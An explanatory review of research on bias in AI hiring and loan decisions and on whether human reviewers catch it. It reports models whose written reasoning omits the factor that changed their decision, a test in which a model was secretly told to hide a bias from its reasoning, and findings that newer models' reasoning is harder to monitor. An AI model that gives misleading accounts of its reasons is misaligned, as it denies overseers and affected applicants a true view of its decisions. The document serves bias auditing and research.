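Arcuschin and colleagues use an automatic method. A language model reads 30 varied inputs, such as résumés, and proposes factors that might affect a decision, without seeing any decisions by the model under test. For each factor, software then writes two versions of every input, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning. The researchers count the pairs in which the two decisions differ and apply McNemar's test, using a stricter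 significance threshold the more factors they test.

Another language model then reads the reasoning in the discordant pairs and checks whether it gives the factor as a reason for the decision:

citation rate = discordant pairs whose reasoning cites the factor / all discordant pairs

The method drops a factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where it changed the decision. Suppose a sentence about religion changes the decision in 200 pairs. If the reasoning cites religion in 50 of them, the rate is 25% and the method reports an unverbalized bias. If it cites religion in 80, the rate is 40% and the method reports nothing, even though religion changed the decision without being mentioned in the other 120. Arcuschin and colleagues say the exact threshold matters little, because the reasoning tends to cite a factor either often or rarely.

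For hiring, they used 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description and asked seven models whether to interview each candidate. The table shows, in percentage points, the unverbalized biases they found. A dash means the method reported none.

| | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black-coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
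| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

Some models have a range because the method tested the same factor in several ways, such as swapping pronouns or changing "Neil" to "Neila". Every gap favours women or Black-coded names, as in most paired tests of models released after 2023. The individual figures are rough, and across the study's three tasks, about a third of the biases have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

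QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. A follow-up test by Arcuschin and colleagues suggested that the preference was partly about ethnicity or culture, not just speaking several languages. An auditor with a fixed list of race and gender cues would not have tested for a preference for Spanish speakers. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave the user to judge whether it is unfair.

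An example from the loan task shows why reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect bias. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason in either case. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would probably have found it sensible.

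Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, so roughly 90 more pairs favoured the minority religion than the majority one. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Someone who read enough of these responses might have become suspicious, but would not have learned how often religion affected the decision.

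A dash in the table can mean that the factor had no detectable effect, that the method did not propose it for that model, or that the model's reasoning cited it too often for the method to keep it, so a dash does not show that the model is unbiased. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes noted a person's likely ethnicity and called it irrelevant. The method can count such a remark as a citation and drop the factor, even if ethnicity affected the decision.

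To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants with certain features and to leave this out of its reasoning. The method found 34 of 40 such biases and correctly identified the direction of all 34. It also correctly reported nothing in 40 other cases, where the model was told to state the bias openly.

A bias that nobody planted may be harder to find, since the method tests only factors that a language model proposes. The rewritten inputs can also differ in more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, and some flawed ones may have passed. The hiring test used only one job, in software engineering, so the advantage for women might be different for nurses or drivers.

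Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make its written reasoning more complete. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, had as many unverbalized biases as a comparable model that wasn't. Newer models may reveal even less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, though they are not about hiring.

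### Editing the activations that carry race and gender

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate almost eliminated bias in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such a test with real information technology résumés, varying the candidate's name and adding one of four anti-bias instructions. The four open models they tested had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

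They then made the request more realistic by adding a company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates and women. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

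Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That second test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone. An employer could therefore test a model, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence about how selective the company is.

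Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the models' written reasoning, even in conditions where the models were measurably biased. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender had changed the decision, and found no acknowledgment of either.

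Since instructions had failed, they tried changing the models' activations. The method does not require knowing what any single neuron does. It looks for the direction that separates one group from the other. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after adjusting for how much each activation normally varies and scaling to a length of 1, gives the direction u. If r₁ and r₂ are the group averages, the neutral midpoint along that direction is

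b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, which measures how far a set of activations lies along u. When the model processes a résumé, the edit replaces its activations v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

This moves every résumé to the midpoint and leaves everything unrelated to u as it was.

An invented layer with two neurons shows the effect, if we ignore the adjustment for variation. If the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), they differ by (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, and their midpoint is 4.5. Suppose the same résumé produces activations of (6.5, 4.5) with a White name and (3.5, 0.5) with a Black name. These lie at 7.5 and 2.5 along u, so the edit moves both to 4.5 by subtracting 3u from the first and adding 2u to the second. Both become (4.7, 2.1), so later layers receive the same input for either name.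 In a real model, names also affect activations in other ways, so the edit makes the two versions more alike but not identical.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and to every word of the input. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5, even with the realistic details. They had found the directions using artificial texts, so the edit also worked on material quite different from those texts.

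Another test of the race edit used résumés that had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network, which can be a proxy for race. The models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can suggest many things besides race, but the edit greatly reduced this gap, which is evidence that the models had been responding to race.

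The edit reduced the models' general ability only slightly, lowering scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Setting the models' position along u to zero, instead of to the midpoint, left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

This method requires access to the model's activations, so the researchers could not apply it to the three commercial models. Someone also has to name the attribute in advance and supply examples of both groups. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with White candidates and men with women, so the results don't show whether editing would work as well for age or disability.

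### Switching off neurons

A more drastic approach is to find the neurons that respond to a group cue and switch them off. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, tried this on three small language models. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and scored each neuron by how much its average activation changed:

bias score = average over all pairs of |activation for one sentence − activation for the other|

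They then switched off the neurons with the highest scores and gave the models a standard set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions contain the answer. Others don't give enough information for one, so a model that names a group may be relying on a stereotype. The table shows the results for religion. A positive number means the model leaned towards the stereotype, and a negative number means it leaned against it.

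| | Answer not in the text | Answer in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, unchanged | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 neuron off | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 neurons off | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 40 neurons off | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unchanged | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 5 neurons off | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 20 neurons off | 1.5% | −1.7% |

Switching off more neurons did not steadily reduce the bias. In the smaller model, switching off five neurons reduced the bias on one kind of question and increased it on the other, while switching off 40 increased it on both. In the larger model, switching off 20 neurons reversed the bias on one kind of question. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The effects on the text the models wrote were also unpredictable. Switching off the same five neurons made a sentence about a Black man and a police officer less violent, but added racial hostility to one about a Latino family.

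Part of the problem is that the bias score leaves out plus and minus signs. Suppose four neurons change a woman's score by −6, +5, −3 and +1 points, which puts women 3 points behind. Switching them off one by one, largest effect first, puts women 3 points ahead, then 2 behind, then 1 ahead, and finally level. Knowing the signs would help, but switching off only the two neurons that lower the score would leave women 6 points ahead.

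Martra and colleagues cite an earlier study that did take direction into account. In it, Voria and colleagues selected neurons that pushed a model towards a stereotyped answer, usually one to three for each stereotype. Switching these neurons off consistently made that answer less likely.

One neuron scored well above the rest for religion, but switching it off alone hardly changed the smaller model's overall results. Martra and colleagues conclude that other neurons made up for its absence, as in the two-neuron example. The neuron may also never have had much influence, because the score measures how strongly a neuron responds to a word, which it can do without affecting the answer.

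Switching off up to 40 neurons (the smaller model has about 131,000) barely changed general ability. A developer could therefore make a model more biased this way without noticing any loss of quality.

### Whether a behaviour has a circuit of its own

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often look for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour. If there were a circuit for racial bias in hiring, a developer could remove it, and an auditor could check whether it was active. For this to work, the circuit would have to be consistent, with mostly the same parts involved from one résumé to the next, and specific, so that removing it did not damage the model's other behaviour.

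Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for both properties using five models and six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions. None of the tasks concerned bias. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they identified the 10% of the model's parts that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in that top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with large components, each of which can contain thousands of neurons, and once with single neurons.

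| | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is off, compared with other tasks' circuits | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent but not specific to a task. Switching off the circuit for addition would hurt performance on science questions about as much as switching off the circuit for science questions. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but they contained only a small fraction of the neurons that mattered in any one example. In one model, the researchers also tested features, which are patterns that a second network learns to identify in the model's activity, and found similar results to those for neurons.

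The results also depended on the method used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. At the level of large components, two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. An auditor who reported finding the circuit for racial bias would therefore have to show that another method finds it too.

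Bias might behave differently from addition or science questions, but a developer has no reason to assume so. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the findings are less of a problem for Karvonen and Marks's method because it changes a direction across many neurons without removing any parts.

### The debate over single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenges the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, helped establish that view. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons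 interpretable.

Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron that first detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata stresses that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

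Others have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace circuits with about as few neurons as learned features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

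They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So single neurons may be easy to understand even when a decision depends on many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word or part of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

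If most neurons are readable, an auditor could list the ones that are active while a model processes a résumé. An active neuron for women's colleges or foreign-sounding names would suggest a factor to test, even if nobody had thought of it. This could help with the main weakness of Arcuschin and colleagues' method, which depends on a language model guessing the right factors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours that a model had acquired through further training. For detecting harmful text, however, neurons usually did worse than programs trained on labelled examples.

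An active neuron for gender would not prove bias, because a model needs to represent gender to use the right pronoun in a summary. As with a large attribution, the auditor would still have to run a paired test. A readable neuron for a postcode also would not reveal that the postcode is a proxy for race. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unknown whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose designs are secret, and those include many of the models that employers rent.

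### Tracing a decision back to training examples

Reading activations can help show how a model arrives at a biased decision, but not where the bias came from. The most direct way to find out whether a training example contributed is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million rounds of training. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate each example's effect without retraining.

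Let θ̂ be the model's weights after training, L(z) its error on the training example z, and f the output of interest, such as one applicant's score. The influence of z is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how quickly a quantity changes as each weight changes. The gradient of L describes how the example pulls on the weights. H, called the Hessian, describes how strongly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place, so multiplying the pull by the inverse of H gives the change in the weights. The gradient of f converts that change into a change in the output. The result is the rate at which f changes as z counts for more in training. Deleting z from a training set of n examples changes f by about −influence(z) / n.

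Suppose a simple model gives every applicant from a college the average rating of 101 past employees from that college. The average is 6, and one employee was rated 9. With the usual squared error, the influence of that employee is 9 − 6 = 3, so the formula predicts that deleting the record lowers the score by 3/101, or 0.0297. The true change is 3/100, or 0.03.

To study bias, an auditor can let f be a model's score for a résumé with a White name minus its score for the same résumé with a Black name. Training examples with a large positive influence on f then increase the White name's advantage. If most of them come from one recruiter or office, the auditor can investigate that source.

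The formula assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest possible error, that the error rises in every direction from there, and that deleting one example moves the weights only slightly. Deep networks often don't meet the first two assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum, and changing some combinations of weights hardly affects the error, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers add a small constant to H so that they can invert it, but the results then depend on the constant.

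The calculation also takes a lot of memory and computing time. H has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries. That is too many to store in practice, so researchers use approximations. They also have to compute a gradient for every training example they want to check.

In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2022. In a deep network, the formula poorly predicts the effect of deleting an example and retraining from scratch. It is better at predicting the effect of training the finished model further, with less weight on the example and a penalty for moving far from the current weights and predictions. An auditor who wants to know what a model would have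 been like without certain records may therefore get an estimate of the effect of this further training instead.

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to large language models with up to 52 billion weights, using an approximation of H, with mixed results. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share an idea with the output, not just its wording. Influence was usually spread over many passages. One weakness was that the estimated influence fell to almost zero when a passage mentioned two key phrases in the opposite order.

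Zhe Li and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the tasks they tested on language models, partly because changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. The same year, Chang and colleagues used a related method to search all 160 billion words and word fragments in the training text of a model with 8 billion weights. It was the best method they tested for finding passages that affected the model's answers to factual questions, but an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the facts. The text that influences a model may therefore not be the text a person would expect, so an auditor who searches the training data for openly sexist passages could miss many of the examples that produced a preference for men.

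An employer that rents a language model usually can't see its training data, but one that trains a small model on its own records can simply retrain it with some records left out. If training takes an hour, an employer with 20 recruiters can leave out each recruiter's decisions in turn and learn within a day how much each one adds to the gap. But if two recruiters share the same bias, leaving out only one may change very little, just as switching off one of the two neurons did, so the employer would have to leave out both.

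## Whether human reviewers catch a biased recommendation

Many employers have a person check what the software recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Guidance on hiring software, including the EU AI Act, also favours keeping a person involved. Part of Workday's defence in the Mobley lawsuit is that employers make the decisions. But a reviewer protects applicants from a biased tool only if they notice its bad recommendations and override them.

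### Copying the advice

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then chose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. An earlier group of participants had given the other four résumés similar quality ratings. All candidates had men's names, and the names and clubs on each résumé signalled race.

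Reviewers who avoided the decoy had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, so fair reviewers would pick two White candidates about half the time.

Participants did the task once without advice and then three times with recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had scripted. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and nobody from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as three real language models had in a simulation, or favoured the other group equally often. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates, with the AI figures averaged over the three racial comparisons.

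| Advice | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
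| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the bias was severe, participants favoured the same group as the AI in about 85% to 91% of cases.

These rates slightly overstate the effect of the advice, because about half of the participants would have favoured the same group anyway. The 90.4% for well-paid jobs is roughly the rate expected if people copied the advice 81% of the time and otherwise chose as they did without it (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.493 = 0.90). Human review removed about a fifth of the severe bias, measured as the distance from an even split, for well-paid jobs and a little under a third for low-paid ones.

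Participants had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations, however. The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Each person also saw only one severely biased list, which is not enough to reveal a bias, because a fair tool that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick two from the same group one time in three. A recruiter who sees hundreds of lists is more likely to notice a pattern, though perhaps not if several recruiters share the work.

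A low opinion of the AI's recommendations only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates still lowered the chance of favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs by 44.6 percentage points. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it fitted a familiar stereotype, such as White candidates for well-paid jobs, but by 49.3 points when it ran against the stereotype. These comparisons, which Wilson and colleagues treat as exploratory, suggest that people guard mainly against the kind of bias they expect.

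The researchers also tried an implicit association test as a remedy. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories, such as a racial group and high status, and some employers use it in bias training. Taking it before screening résumés seemed to make people about 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job, but the evidence is weak. The order of the tasks did affect how differently people treated well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's test scores also didn't predict their decisions. The reported effect combines choices made with and without AI advice, so it doesn't establish that the test made anyone better at resisting a biased AI.

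Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which describes the experiment, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop are insufficient. That seems right for rules that require only a reviewer's presence. But other studies disagree about whether people increase or reduce an AI's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), who studied hiring advice that favoured German or Turkish candidates and found that people relied on it less when they noticed the bias.

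### Advice that moves people towards a disadvantaged group

The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI recommendations, unlike the employers in the field experiments with fictitious résumés. The participants may have chosen more fairly because they knew researchers were watching. Either way, the experiment can't show whether a better tool would correct a biased reviewer.

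*From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026), an article from Macquarie University in Australia, describes one of the university's experiments with 238 human-resources professionals. An even-handed evaluator would have selected disabled candidates 50% of the time, but the professionals selected them only 34% of the time in complex decisions. The gap was much smaller in simple decisions, perhaps because people rely on stereotypes when they have too much to consider.

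The researchers compared a standard AI tool with an "inclusion-focused" one, which prompted evaluators to concentrate on job-relevant skills and drew attention to fairness. In complex decisions, disabled candidates did significantly better with the second tool, which nearly doubled their selection rate in some cases. In some scenarios the rate rose above 50%, which the researchers describe as overcorrection. If the prompts had only helped people judge skills more accurately, equally qualified candidates should have been selected equally often. Some evaluators may instead have understood the prompts as a request to choose the disabled candidate.

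An experiment led by Uta Wilkens at Ruhr University Bochum examined the context surrounding an AI hiring recommendation. The university's summary, *Publication in IJHRM*, reports that 139 people with human-resources expertise made 278 hiring decisions, and that a reliable AI tool alone was not enough to promote diversity. According to ZME Science, each participant filled two medical posts, a chief radiologist and a technical assistant, with the help of a simulated tool that ranked five qualified candidates. The tool placed a man first and a woman with almost the same qualifications second.

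The odds that a participant chose a woman were 154% higher when the tool's explanations mentioned diversity, 308% higher when the organisation had explicit diversity guidelines, and 437% higher for the chief radiologist than for the assistant. Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 20% of participants would otherwise choose a woman, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Raising them by 154% gives 0.635, a probability of about 39%. An increase of 308% would bring the probability to about 50%, and 437% to about 57%.

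These results show that experienced people will pass over an AI's first choice if they have a reason to, but not that doing so made hiring fairer. The outcome was whether someone chose a woman from a list headed by a nearly identical man, and a guideline that asks for diversity could produce the same increase whether or not the ranking was biased. The two posts also differ in more than seniority, so it is hard to say why the radiologist's post had such a large effect.

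Across the three experiments, advice and instructions made people favour disadvantaged groups more in some cases and less in others. This is consistent with the web-developer study by Avery and colleagues, in which evaluators who believed that men were better developers rated women closer to men when they could see the AI's scores. A fairer tool might therefore help an employer whose recruiters are biased, but a biased tool could harm one whose recruiters are fair.

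### Learning the bias

Besides copying a biased tool's recommendations, a reviewer who works with it for long enough may start to make biased judgments on their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using tasks far simpler than hiring.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

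This was bias amplification, and the researchers suspected that inconsistency in people's answers had caused it. To check this, they retrained the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% marked "more sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it classified every group as "more sad" when they were otherwise random.

A new set of 50 people then did the task with the network. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 rounds with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% "more sad" and reached 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying it.

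To find out whether it mattered that the partner was an AI, the researchers varied both who gave the answers and what participants believed.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| Other people | Another person | 11.3% | No significant rise |

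People changed their answers far more often when they believed their partner was an AI, even if the partner's answers really came from other people. Both the AI label and the AI's more biased answers contributed to what people learned over time.

In a second experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised participants' estimates by about 2 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer who sincerely reports ignoring a tool may therefore be wrong.

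Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

Recruiters have much more information than a half-second glimpse of some faces, and people are probably more willing to learn from a machine when they find a task very hard. The researchers don't know how long the effect lasts. They also stopped after one round, without training a second network on the new participants' answers, so the experiment demonstrates each step of a feedback loop but doesn't show that the bias keeps growing.

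Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's score should reduce copying, but these participants always answered first and still absorbed the bias. An employer could check whether its own reviewers have absorbed bias from the AI by occasionally giving them matched résumés without AI advice and comparing the results with those from before it introduced the tool.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

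An explanation might help a reviewer spot a bad reason for a rejection, but only if the explanation is right, which it often isn't, and the reviewer uses it well. Researchers call the second condition appropriate reliance, which means following good recommendations and overriding bad ones.

The evidence from AI advice in general is discouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help, and found that explanations often failed to help people rely on the AI appropriately and sometimes made their reliance less appropriate. Explanations can make people more confident and make the AI seem more useful without improving their decisions. Some studies found that people decided better with explained advice than alone, but this could be because the AI was more accurate than they were and the explanation persuaded them to accept whatever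 it recommended. Explanations that work this way would not help reviewers catch a biased recommendation.

The results also depend on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. Wilson and colleagues cite Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) among the evidence that some types of explanation reduce excessive reliance on AI and others don't. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations were more valuable for difficult tasks.

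Counting how often reviewers override a tool is not enough to show whether an explanation helped. Suppose a tool rejects 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and its explanations highlight an obviously sensitive word, such as "women's", for 30 of the 100. If mistakes are equally common with and without such a word, 6 of those 30 rejections are wrong, as are 14 of the other 70. A reviewer who reacts only to the sensitive words overrides all 30, including the 24 that were correct, and misses the 14 mistakes among the rest.

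| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants rejected | 20 | 14 |
| Other applicants accepted from this group | 0 | 24 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 38 |

This reviewer looks vigilant and may narrow the outcome gap between men and women, but finds mistakes no better than someone who picked 30 rejections at random. The 14 capable people still rejected may include some whom the tool scored lower because of a proxy such as a postcode or a hobby.

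An experiment can test whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong recommendations by measuring how often reviewers override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. If a reviewer who sees explanations overrides 6 of 20 wrong recommendations and 24 of 80 right ones, both rates are 30%, so the explanations did not help the reviewer tell wrong from right. A useful explanation would raise the override rate for wrong recommendations by more than the rate for right ones.

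The Bochum experiment doesn't supply these rates. Its diversity-related explanations made people more likely to choose a woman, but the two leading candidates were too similar for either choice to be clearly wrong. An employer would have trouble calculating the rates too, because it rarely learns which rejections were mistakes. It can more easily compare each group's selection rate before and after human review. If those rates barely change, the reviewers are not correcting any gap the tool produces, even if they read each explanation carefully.
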